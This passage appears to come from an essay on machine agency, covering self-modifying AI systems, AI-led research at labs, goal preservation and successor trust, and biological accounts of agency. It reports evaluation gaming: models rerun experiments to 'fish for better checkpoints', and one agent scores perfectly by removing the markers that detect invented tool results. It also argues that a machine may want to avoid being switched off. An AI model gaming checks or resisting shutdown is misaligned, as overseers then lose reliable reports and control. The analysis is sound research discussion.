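Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model a small part of this control in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a short passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of the passage's implications. Ordinary training software then adjusts the model's weights to fit the list, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. To make the self-edits more useful, the researchers sampled five for each passage, found which one improved the model's answers most, and trained the model to write more like that.

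Before any of this, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself hardly helped:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's first self-edits | 39.7% |
| The passage and text from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and self-edits after practice | 47.0% |

The model learned to write notes that taught it slightly more than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. This changes more than the model's policy, because the notes partly determine what it learns from an experience. But its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it absorbed new ones. It also needed people to supply questions with known answers so that it could tell good notes from bad ones.

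A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold. In both studies, however, self-edits only supply data and settings to a fixed update procedure.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for realistic systems. For example, a tool for running tests may help an agent in the set-up it was tuned for but confuse an agent working in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests changes by trying them instead of requiring proof that they will help.

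Their machine starts with one coding agent, made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, and builds up an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, the machine picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A model reads the logs of that agent's failures and proposes an improvement, which the agent makes in a copy of its own code. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive with its own score. Even weak agents stay, because they may have strong descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their parents.

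After two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, which come from real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. It had learned to replace single pieces of text instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose among them. These improvements also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of a larger set of tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. In a comparison run where the first agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, so the later agents in the main run had become better at improving agents.

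Picking the best of many scores exaggerates progress, however. On Polyglot, a second coding test, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection but only 30.7% on the full test. The first agent scored about 14% on both. Some of the gain on the 50 tasks must have been luck or a close fit to those tasks, though the score on the full test still doubled.

It is also debatable whether any of these agents changed itself. Each one edited a copy and stayed in the archive unchanged, so the lineage adapted, much as a population of bacteria does. Live-SWE-Agent, a later system covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), is a clearer case of self-modification because it rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

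The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure, which its designers wrote for coding, to decide what to improve. This works because repairing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. It would not work for a task like poetry, because writing better poems doesn't make an agent better at changing its code. A second program could improve the procedure, but that program would itself be fixed and would need a third to improve it, and so on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this regress by putting the part that does tasks and the part that makes changes into one program that can edit all of itself.

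Researchers tested an agent that could also revise the part of itself that makes changes. They used two tasks other than coding: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and designing rewards that teach a simulated robot to move. Typical scores rose from 0 to 0.71 on the first task and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the second. When the part that makes changes stayed fixed, scores reached only 0 and 0.21. When it could be revised, that part began to keep records of scores and notes on earlier changes. In one note, it recorded that a revision had overcorrected, so that the agent now accepted 94% of papers.

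The evolved programs were then moved to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, with the part that makes changes held fixed, they produced graders that scored 0.63, while the original program typically made no progress. Moving only the part that makes changes worked almost as well (0.62), but moving only the part that does tasks gave 0.10. This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn how to improve and use that skill on other tasks.

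The original agents scored 0 because their answers were in the wrong format, so part of each gain came from learning the required format. When both kinds of program could modify themselves freely for 200 rounds, those with the head start reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The acquired skill seems to have sped up progress without clearly raising the final score. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

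| System | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | connections | bounds, switching rule |
| SEAL | weights, through the text it writes | training software, questions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | scaffold | model, improvement procedure, selection, tests |
| Hyperagents | scaffold and improvement procedure | model, tasks, tests, selection (in the main experiments) |

In every row, the designers kept control of what counts as success.

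### A laboratory and its models

An AI company can change everything in the right-hand column. Its staff and models together rewrite the scaffolds, the training software and the tests, and decide what behaviour to reward. The company is adaptive in every sense on the list, and would be even if humans did all the work. The models' share of that work has grown recently.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is for August, up from less than 1% in February, and it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share alongside measures of how well people oversee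 the company's agents and where its computing power goes.

Other reports fit the same trend. The Decoder describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague instruction, carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

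Outsiders can check these claims only in part. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a great deal of non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

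A test by Epoch AI shows how far models were from doing such research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The test compared their methods with a recent human one, unknown to both models, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no gain.

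Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A self-modifying system that judged its own changes this way would steadily accumulate useless ones.

The two findings are compatible. Claude can lead many pieces of work in a company where people choose the overall direction, even if models still fail to invent a good method from scratch. The Epoch AI test also used only one human method as its standard. Two newer models came closer to matching that method but fell short, and they had probably read about it. For now, the company as a whole rewrites its own learning rule, and the models are increasingly important parts of it.

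### Would an agent change its own goals?

A system that can rewrite any of its code can in principle rewrite its goals. In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that it would usually refuse to, because an agent judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. If an agent loves books and someone offers to make it enjoy burning them, it can foresee that it would then destroy books, which is a terrible result by its present goals. An agent therefore has a reason to protect its goals, whatever they are.

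Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might care what its own goals are, save resources by forgetting part of them, or gain by becoming the kind of agent that others are afraid to oppose. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that the argument also depends on how an agent evaluates the future. They distinguished three kinds of agent.

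Suppose a robot assigns a utility of 1 to each book it repairs and can repair three a day for the next ten days. It could replace its utility function with one that gives 100 a day whatever happens, but then it would have no reason to repair anything.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future self to | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | act on its new goals | 30 | 1,000 |
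| Ignorant | its present utility function | carry on as now, whatever it changes | 30 | 30 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | act on its new goals | 30 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot accepts eagerly, the ignorant one sees no difference and might accept by accident, and only the realistic robot refuses. Everitt and his co-authors proved that a realistic agent makes only safe changes to itself, meaning that its future behaviour is still as good as possible by its original utility function.

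This result supports Omohundro, but only for agents that perfectly foresee what a change will do. In 2021 Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed that the guarantee fails for agents that reason imperfectly, because small mistakes in modifying themselves can compound and make their performance exponentially worse. Every real agent reasons imperfectly, so an agent that wants to keep its goals may still lose them.

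Composite agents further complicate Omohundro's argument, because it can apply to the members, who may then have a reason to change the goals of the whole. When the members of Wentworth and Lorell's committee agree to give up their vetoes, to everyone's expected benefit, they change the committee's preferences but keep their own. Something similar may happen when a person with conflicting desires resolves to become more patient.

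### Trusting a more capable successor

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, building a successor that shares one's goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same. To such an agent, its future self is just another part of the environment. The present agent chooses what the successor will be like, and in that sense has all the power, but the successor is much more intelligent.

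The realistic robot could work out exactly what its future self would do. An agent can't do this for a cleverer successor, because predicting the successor's every move would require being as clever. The agent has to trust the successor to pursue its goals well without knowing what the successor will do. People do this on a small scale when they plan a drive through an unfamiliar city and leave the details to their future selves.

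Making this trust rigorous runs into a theorem from logic. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and its successor will reason in the same formal system. To approve the successor in advance, the agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If $\Box P$ means that there is a proof of the statement $P$, it needs $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$. But Löb's theorem states that

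$$\text{if } \Box P \to P \text{ is provable, then } P \text{ is provable.}$$

An agent that could prove its own reasoning sound for every statement could prove any statement, including that a fatal modification is safe. An agent could instead accept only successors that reason in a weaker system, but then each generation would have to be weaker than the last. An agent that must press a button some day, and trusts its future self to do it without proof, can put the task off for ever. *Embedded Agency* notes that partial solutions exist only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one.

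The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the theorem because it tests its successors instead of proving anything about them. But Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify harmful tendencies. In a side experiment, they used the machine to reduce how often an agent invented tool results, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them. They suggest keeping one part unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and stop it. Like the original agent, that part would face the difficulty of judging something more capable than itself.

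### When it is still the same agent

If an owner replaces a thermostat with a better one, nothing has adapted. The adaptive condition therefore applies only if something stays the same while the rules change, and there are several candidates for what stays the same.

An agent can remain the same agent without keeping the same material, since animals replace most of their molecules and remain the same animals. Having the same goals isn't enough to make two things the same agent, since two strangers who both want world peace are not one agent. Goals still look more promising than material as a criterion, because a realistic agent would be content to hand over to anything that shared its goals. But if keeping the same goals were essential, no agent could change its goals and remain the same agent.

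Continuity is a better answer. A woman at sixty may share few goals with the girl she was at ten, but each year's version of her grew out of the last. But software can branch. If an agent in the archive has three offspring, all three are equally continuous with it, yet they can't all be the same agent as their parent without being the same as each other. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered cases like this for people and concluded that what matters is continuity rather than identity. Continuity can branch and come in degrees.

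Xie takes a more practical approach. In 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine that contains a complete description of itself, but the description doesn't specify which individual a copy is. Dalek adds a ledger of what has happened to each machine. Even if two copies have the same description, their ledgers differ from the moment they separate.

The coding assistant's design can change while its history stays the same, as when the company replaces its language model but keeps its memory file. It is reasonable to treat it as the same assistant when asking why it wrote last week's line about dates, because that question is about its history. But anyone who wants to know whether it will edit the tests to make them pass should treat it as a new assistant, because the results of earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

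## Whether a machine's goals can be its own

Even if a coding assistant meets all five conditions, it loses nothing if it never manages to repair the leap-year function, whereas a bacterium that keeps missing its food soon dies. Because of this difference, some biologists and philosophers think that repairing the function is the human's goal and the assistant is only a means to it.

The purposive condition doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, accepts that algorithms can have purposes, some autonomy and models of the physical world, so he could accept that a machine meets much of the five-part definition. He still denies that algorithms are agents, because their goals always come from a programmer, a designer or some other outside source. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, similarly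 conclude that a machine's apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who made it.

### Goals that come from staying in existence

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, work this idea out most fully. They set three requirements for an agent:

- Individuality: the system sets itself apart from its surroundings, so no observer has to draw the boundary. A gas in a container fails, because only the container holds it together.
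- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system acts according to goals or norms that it generates itself, and it can fail to meet them.

A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions, because it is an individual, it is the source of its movement, and the movement follows a norm. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor follows no norm, so it isn't an action. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what its body needs, but the mother is the source of the warming, so it isn't the kitten's action.

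Asymmetry is hard to define. It can't mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, because someone who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way as someone who falls. Barandiaran and his co-authors therefore describe an agent as something that sometimes changes the conditions of its own interaction with the world. If $S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ the state of its environment, then

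$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other under a set of conditions $Q$. In the third, the agent changes some of those conditions, $p$, during an interval $T$. For example, the diver's muscles change her conditions when they move her off the rock and into free fall. The paper includes the caveat that a modeller can often choose whether to call something a condition or an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents has the same problem with the choice between outcomes and mechanisms.

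The argument for norms starts from how an organism stays in existence. A cell is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down in isolation. The network lasts only if its processes go a certain way, so some conditions are good or bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks. A cell can fail to keep its membrane intact, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. If the cell also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep the network going, it acts on a norm of its own. The paper quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that the intrinsic goal of metabolism is "to be".

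The weakest step in the argument is from "it will stop unless this happens" to "this ought to happen." A candle flame's heat melts wax, and the melted wax feeds the flame, so each process needs the other, but hardly anyone would say that a flame has failed at something when it goes out. The flame doesn't meet the full definition because it doesn't adjust to threats. But in this account, norms are supposed to come from the self-sustaining network alone, before any adjustment. If the flame has no norms, then norms must depend partly on adjustment, which even a thermostat can do.

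The coding assistant fails the definition because its parts don't run down in isolation. A memory file will be the same after a year on a disk. Barandiaran and his co-authors also say that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed. But they don't require an agent to be alive. The processes in the network could be habits, or patterns of activity in a nervous system.

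A program might earn money by repairing code and use the money to rent the servers it runs on, which would let it keep earning. When its funds got low, it would take easier jobs. Such a program comes close to meeting the 2009 definition. Jaeger would still exclude it, because he requires an agent to manufacture its own physical components, as a cell makes its proteins and membranes. Although the two accounts sound alike, a machine that someone might actually build could count as an agent under one and not the other.

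### Eight criteria, five of them new

Potter and Mitchell give a longer list, with eight criteria for saying that a whole system causes what it does.

| Criterion | What it requires | Nearest of the five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | a physical boundary, and work that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | none |
| Persistence | continued existence through time | none |
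| Endogenous activity | activity that begins inside the system | none |
| Holistic integration | parts that affect each other so much that no single part determines what the system does | emergent, in part |
| Low-level indeterminacy | physics that leaves the next state partly open | none |
| Multiple realisability | effects that depend on a pattern and not on its exact physical details | none |
| Historicity | a past that explains why the system responds as it does | adaptive, in part |
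| Agent-level normativity | things that are good or bad for the whole system | purposive, in part |

(Persistence here means continuing to exist, whereas in Fulda's account of purpose it means keeping to a course.)

Some of the five criteria without a counterpart are no obstacle for machines. Every physical system has low-level indeterminacy if any does, so this can't separate a bacterium from a computer. Software is unusually multiply realisable, because the same program runs on quite different chips. Endogenous activity is a more likely obstacle. Potter and Mitchell report that a mental task typically changes activity in the relevant brain areas by only 1–2% of the background level, so a brain is nearly as active at rest as during a task. The assistant does nothing between tasks, but a developer could let it run continuously and choose its own jobs, so this difference might not last.

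Potter and Mitchell describe organisms as actively making inferences about the world, but anticipation isn't one of the eight criteria. They treat every criterion as a matter of degree and don't restrict agency to living things.

Potter and Mitchell also trace goals to a different source. A food chemical means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors survived by moving toward it, so meaning comes from a history of selection as well as from what keeps the cell alive now. Davidson's copy in the swamp has a working metabolism but no history. Barandiaran and his co-authors could therefore say that it has norms from its first second, but in Potter and Mitchell's sense it would have none until it had learned something.

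The historical account better supports the idea that a language model's goals can be its own. Training, like natural selection, keeps some patterns and discards others according to their effects, so there is a historical reason why a model responds to an error message as it does. But natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, while training favours accurate predictions or high scores. Potter and Mitchell call survival and reproduction the criteria in natural selection, which allows for other kinds of selection with other criteria.

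### Small worlds and large ones

Jaeger's further argument concerns the kind of world a system lives in. In a small world, every problem is well-defined, whereas in a large one, information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and a system has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of water, which matters in different ways to different organisms. To a paramecium, a single-celled organism, water is like syrup that it has to drill through. A porpoise hardly notices the water's thickness and has to deal with its flow instead.

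They argue that relevance depends on goals, so nothing can be relevant to a system that doesn't want anything, and that true motivation comes only from being fragile and mortal. In their view, an algorithm has no such motivation, and everything in its world, including its instructions and data, has a defined format. They conclude that algorithms can't solve the problem of relevance because algorithms never encounter it.

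The premise about formats would also rule out bacteria, which Jaeger counts as agents. A bacterium's receptors fix in advance what it can detect. Barandiaran and his co-authors note that when *E. coli* swims toward food, its surroundings amount, for the bacterium, to a single quantity that rises and falls. This is a much narrower format than text.

Recent evidence counts against the premise about ill-defined problems. In 2023, Jaeger listed seven characteristics of general intelligence and held that algorithms could deal only with reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. He thought they could not manage common sense, ambiguity, new ways of representing knowledge, or setting their own goals, and he saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon. But a coding assistant that gets the message "the dates look wrong" now has to decide which of several thousand files matter and what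 "wrong" means, and it often succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. Models still misjudge relevance, as when cues that merely looked like goals affected an agent's behaviour in a 2026 test, but a system can only make that mistake if it faces the problem of judging relevance in the first place.

Jaeger can reply that a machine's success at ill-defined tasks is mimicry. He expects algorithms to outdo people at particular cognitive tasks and doesn't think this makes them agents. But if he replies this way, such success no longer counts as evidence, and his argument depends entirely on the claim that a machine has no goals of its own. The small-world argument then adds little to the argument from self-maintenance.

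Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms find what is relevant. Even if this is true, an algorithm might find what is relevant in some other way, just as a calculator can add as accurately as an accountant without reproducing what happens in the accountant's head.

### Evolution as an outside source of goals

Jaeger predicts that language models will never set their own goals, because people program them for specific tasks, such as completing phrases. One reply is that no bacterium chose its goals either. Natural selection produced the machinery that makes it swim toward sugar long before that bacterium existed. If a goal that comes from outside can't be an agent's own, organisms have almost no goals of their own.

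Defenders of self-maintenance can accept this and emphasize consequences rather than origins. Whatever built the bacterium, its existence now depends on whether it finds sugar, while the assistant's existence doesn't depend on leap years. This is a better argument than Jaeger's point about who supplied the task, but animals that ruin themselves are a problem for it. Males of the marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die shortly after the breeding season, whereas males that experimenters keep from mating live longer. Mating is surely one of their goals, but it doesn't keep them alive. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring and other relatives. That explanation relies on evolutionary history, so accepting it means giving up the idea that an individual's survival is the source of all its goals.

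AI systems might also come to protect themselves as a means to some other goal, whereas a cell's goals serve its survival. A machine with any long-term goal may have a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once someone has switched it off.

### Continuity between organisms and machines

Functionalists hold that what something does matters more than what it is made of. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, both executives at Google, argue in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* that life was computational from the start. They point out that von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which reads a description of itself, has the same basic requirements as a general-purpose computer.

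They also describe an experiment by a Google team that begins with a "soup" of random strings, each 64 bytes long. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, eight are instructions in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picks two strings at random, joins them, runs the result as a program, separates them and puts them back. The program can rewrite the joined string, so each run may change both halves. Hardly anything happens for a long time, but after a few million runs, strings appear that copy themselves.

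Nobody gave these strings the task of copying, so the experiment is evidence that not everything an algorithm does serves a target someone set. It is much weaker evidence that the strings have goals. The purposive condition requires a system to find another way to reach its goal when something blocks it, and a string that copies itself whenever it runs may not do that. The strings also don't have to do anything to stay intact between meetings.

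Jaeger and colleagues object that calling life a computation confuses a simulation with the thing it simulates. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika answer that a full-sized model railway would be a real railway. This is true of railways because a full-sized model could carry passengers. It is true of goals only if having a goal is a matter of what a system does, and the two sides disagree about that.

Michael Levin, who describes living things as layers of problem-solving agents, also favours continuity. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, quote a definition in which he ties agency to how much one must consider a system's goals and preferences to predict, control or communicate with it. This definition doesn't require the system to be alive. DiFrisco and Gawne reject the idea that simple organisms must have a little of whatever complex ones have. Flight evolved gradually in birds, but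 it doesn't help to say that their wingless ancestors could fly to a lesser degree. This is a fair reason not to assume that even the simplest living things have some agency, but it doesn't show where agency begins.

### Whether biology needs agency at all

DiFrisco and Gawne mainly dispute the idea that organisms have a special kind of agency. They recognise two sorts of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other involves mental representations of goals, which only some animals have. They see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that requires a concept of agency to explain.

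Wound healing is one of their examples. Saying that a wound heals because the organism pursues the goal of healing doesn't let us predict when healing will go wrong, as it does when a tumour forms. Biologists can investigate such failures by studying the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell growth. Similarly, *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose is low and lactose is available. This switch between two stable states could be called a choice, but some non-living chemical mixtures switch between states too.

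They also criticise using persistence and plasticity as marks of purpose, which raises the trivialisation problem again. Animals that start in very different conditions and face many disturbances all die in the end, but death isn't their goal.

DiFrisco and Gawne's critique does less damage to Barandiaran and his co-authors, who use "agency" to mean a certain kind of mechanism, not a rival to mechanism. DiFrisco and Gawne make the same point about related accounts based on metabolism, and add that these accounts could do without the word. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball complains that they have attacked a broad target, though he agrees that anyone who puts agency beyond the reach of natural selection would need strong proof.

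Another, more modest reason to keep talking about goals is that it can be convenient. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they risk leaving things out. Fulda asks for more than convenience, since one of his two standards for a scientific account of agency is that explanations can't do without it.

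### Agency as a status that people grant

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social situations. They reject the assumption, shared by all the views discussed so far, that agency, if it exists, belongs to individual systems. In their view, researchers should ask when people start treating an AI system as an agent and holding it accountable, rather than whether it is one.

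In some languages, grammar gives anthropologists clues about whom speakers regard as an agent. Samoan speakers, for example, can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". English speakers can hide agency more easily. Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent after talking to it, while others did not. They call talk of "increasing agency" in AI models nonsensical, and they warn that companies have an incentive to encourage it, because the public may then blame an opaque neural network instead of its developers.

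This account explains a good deal about blame, but it can't replace the others. Bacteria swam toward food for billions of years before anyone could attribute agency to them, and an AI assistant can delete the wrong file whether or not anyone regards it as an agent. Another problem is who does the attributing. Barandiaran and his co-authors argue that if a system needs an observer to mark it out as an individual, then that observer needs another observer, and so on without end. Timaite and Castelle could reply that people grant agency to each other, but something must still distinguish people from things that can't grant it, such as rocks.

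Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that AI researchers should rely much less on the concept of an agent. They call most present systems "agentic", meaning that they appear to have agency, and reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, currently only organisms. Language models multiply large arrays of numbers, and in their view words like "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical detail to that description. They worry that such words lead researchers to try to engineer vague mental states. They would prefer research on the dynamics of whole systems, on world models, and on materials that compute through their physical properties.

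The word "goal" adds nothing to the arithmetic that an AI assistant performs. But using that arithmetic to predict the assistant's next edit means running the assistant. People can make a rougher prediction with almost no effort by assuming that it is trying to make the tests pass. If engineers built better systems after giving up the concept of a goal, this would show that the concept is a poor guide to design, but people might still need it to predict what the finished systems do.

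### What evidence could settle

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two ways of identifying agents. The architectural approach studies the inner workings of clear cases of agents and generalises from them, while the behavioural approach relies only on what a candidate does. The argument from self-maintenance is architectural, so its result depends on which clear cases it starts with. If they are all organisms, they share metabolism, but also cells and carbon chemistry, and the argument needs further support to show which of these features matters for agency.

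An experimenter could test whether having something at stake affects what a system can do by running many copies of the code-repairing program, making half of them pay for their own servers, and paying the bills of the rest. If Jaeger and colleagues are right, only systems with something to lose should be able to cope with unfamiliar and ill-defined problems. The experimenter would have to count the copies that went bankrupt, because leaving them out would make the self-funding group look better than it was. A clear difference would only partly support the claim, since a program that pays its bills still doesn't manufacture itself. Equal performance would count against the claim about abilities, but not against a definition that simply requires a stake.

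Evidence could bear on the other positions too. Functionalists would have a stronger case if strings in a digital soup began to find new ways of copying themselves when the old ones stopped working. DiFrisco and Gawne ask for a successful prediction that biologists could make by treating an organism as an agent, but couldn't make from mechanisms and natural selection. Researchers could test the relational view by keeping the AI system the same, changing the setting, and seeing whether people's judgements change. If they do, it would show that attribution is social, but there could still be a right answer, as there was when people disagreed about whether whales were fish.

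Even after all these experiments, two people could agree about how an assistant works, what it will do next and what happens to it if it fails, but still disagree about whether it is an agent. They would then disagree only about what the word means. The disagreement over measurement is also partly about words. Timaite and Castelle endorse an anthropologist's view that nobody can measure agency as a quantity, while MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness in bits. Both could be right, because the anthropologist's view is about a social status and MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour.

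"Its own" is ambiguous as well. If it means that nothing outside the system supplied the goal, neither bacteria nor machines have goals of their own. If it means that the system's existence depends on the goal, most bacteria have goals of their own but the coding assistant doesn't. People also call a goal someone's own when that person would resist attempts to change it, as Omohundro's book lover would. A program whose existence doesn't depend on its goals could still have goals of its own in that sense, and developers can find out whether it does by trying to change them.

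## Applying the five conditions together, from thermostats to teams of AI agents

The five-part definition doesn't ask whose goals a system pursues, so one can apply it to bacteria, firms and software in the same way. But the answers depend on how one reads each condition. The table below uses these readings:

- Composite: the system contains parts that are themselves agents in the ordinary sense, so that treating them as pursuing goals helps to predict them.
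- Emergent: it can do something that none of its parts can do alone and that isn't just a sum of what they do.
- Purposive: its behaviour changes appropriately if someone changes either the circumstances or the goal.
- Anticipatory: it uses predictions to choose what to do, and it could use the same predictions for other choices.
- Adaptive: experience changes how it would respond to the same situation, the change outlasts the task, and the system makes the change itself.

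The thermostat includes its heater. The recommender system, which picks the videos each person sees on a website, includes the software that retrains it every night on what people clicked. The chat assistant keeps notes between conversations and can use a few tools.

| System | Composite | Emergent | Purposive | Anticipatory | Adaptive | All five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | yes | slightly | no | no | no |
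| Bacterium | doubtful | yes | yes | probably not | in some species | probably not |
| Ant colony | yes | yes | yes | doubtful | slightly | doubtful |
| Firm | yes | usually | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recommender system | no | yes | yes | one step ahead | yes | no |
| Language model without a scaffold | no | yes | doubtful | a few words ahead | no | no |
| Chat assistant | no | yes | yes | partly | yes | no |
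| Coding assistant | only with subagents | yes | yes | probably | yes | only with subagents |
| Team of AI agents | yes | sometimes | if it has a shared goal | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |

### The hard cases

The firm meets the five conditions best, and the bacterium probably fails. This reverses the usual order. Biehl treats living organisms as the primary examples of agents, and companies and nation states as more controversial ones. The conditions favour firms because a firm has employees who are agents, a budget with forecasts for next year, and managers who rewrite its procedures.

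Whether a bacterium is adaptive is less clear. It inherits most of the rules it follows from its ancestors. But some bacteria that survive an attack by a virus keep a fragment of the virus's DNA and use it to recognise and cut up the same virus later. In these bacteria, the cell's own machinery makes a lasting change to its rules in response to experience.

An ant colony's scent trails record where ants have found food, so they are more like memory than anticipation. Some colonies store seeds before winter, but they probably follow an evolved schedule. There is better evidence of adaptation, since rock ant colonies that have to move nest repeatedly get faster at it. The colony improves because its members change, but this seems enough to count as adaptation, since a firm learns in much the same way.

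For a language model without a scaffold, purpose is the difficult condition to judge. The model passes half of the test, because changing the prompt changes what it aims at. The other half requires circumstances that can go wrong, and the model's only circumstance while it writes a reply is its own text.

A team of AI agents is the hardest case, because what is true of the members may not be true of the team. Suppose one agent writes code, another tests it and a third reviews it. If they work from a shared plan and the other two take over when the tester breaks down, the team has a purpose. If each agent only does its own job and passes on the result, the team may be only an aggregate of capabilities. A reviewer that learns from a mistake makes the team adaptive only if the lesson changes what the team does.

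### A verdict that depends on the reading

The recommender system fails only the composite condition, and only if "composite" means made of agents. Its parts include a program that picks out a few hundred candidate videos and another that estimates how likely a person is to watch each one, and neither is much like an agent. The system meets all five conditions if "composite" means either built by other agents or dependent on them to operate. It depends on people to operate because its goal is to keep them watching, and without them it would have nothing to pursue.

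The software is the same under both readings, so someone who suspects that it is gradually changing people's tastes has the same reason to investigate either way.

A different reading of emergence also changes some cells in the table. Watson asks whether a whole has more agency than its parts combined, rather than whether it has a new ability. The thermostat would then no longer get a "yes" for emergence, because a sensor and a heater have hardly any goals for the whole to serve better.

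### How the conditions combine

The composite and emergent conditions both refer to parts, but not necessarily to the same parts. A coding assistant that starts three copies of itself is composite because of the copies, but each copy has the same model and tools, so any of them could repair the leap-year function alone. The assistant can do things that its model and scaffold can't do separately, but neither of those is an agent. If the same parts have to satisfy both conditions, the assistant meets them only when the job is too big for a single copy.

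In the table, each condition can use a different division of the system into parts. Requiring the same division throughout seems closer to the definition's underlying idea that a group of agents forms a larger agent with abilities of its own. This requirement would make little difference to the ant colony or the firm, but many coding assistants would no longer qualify.

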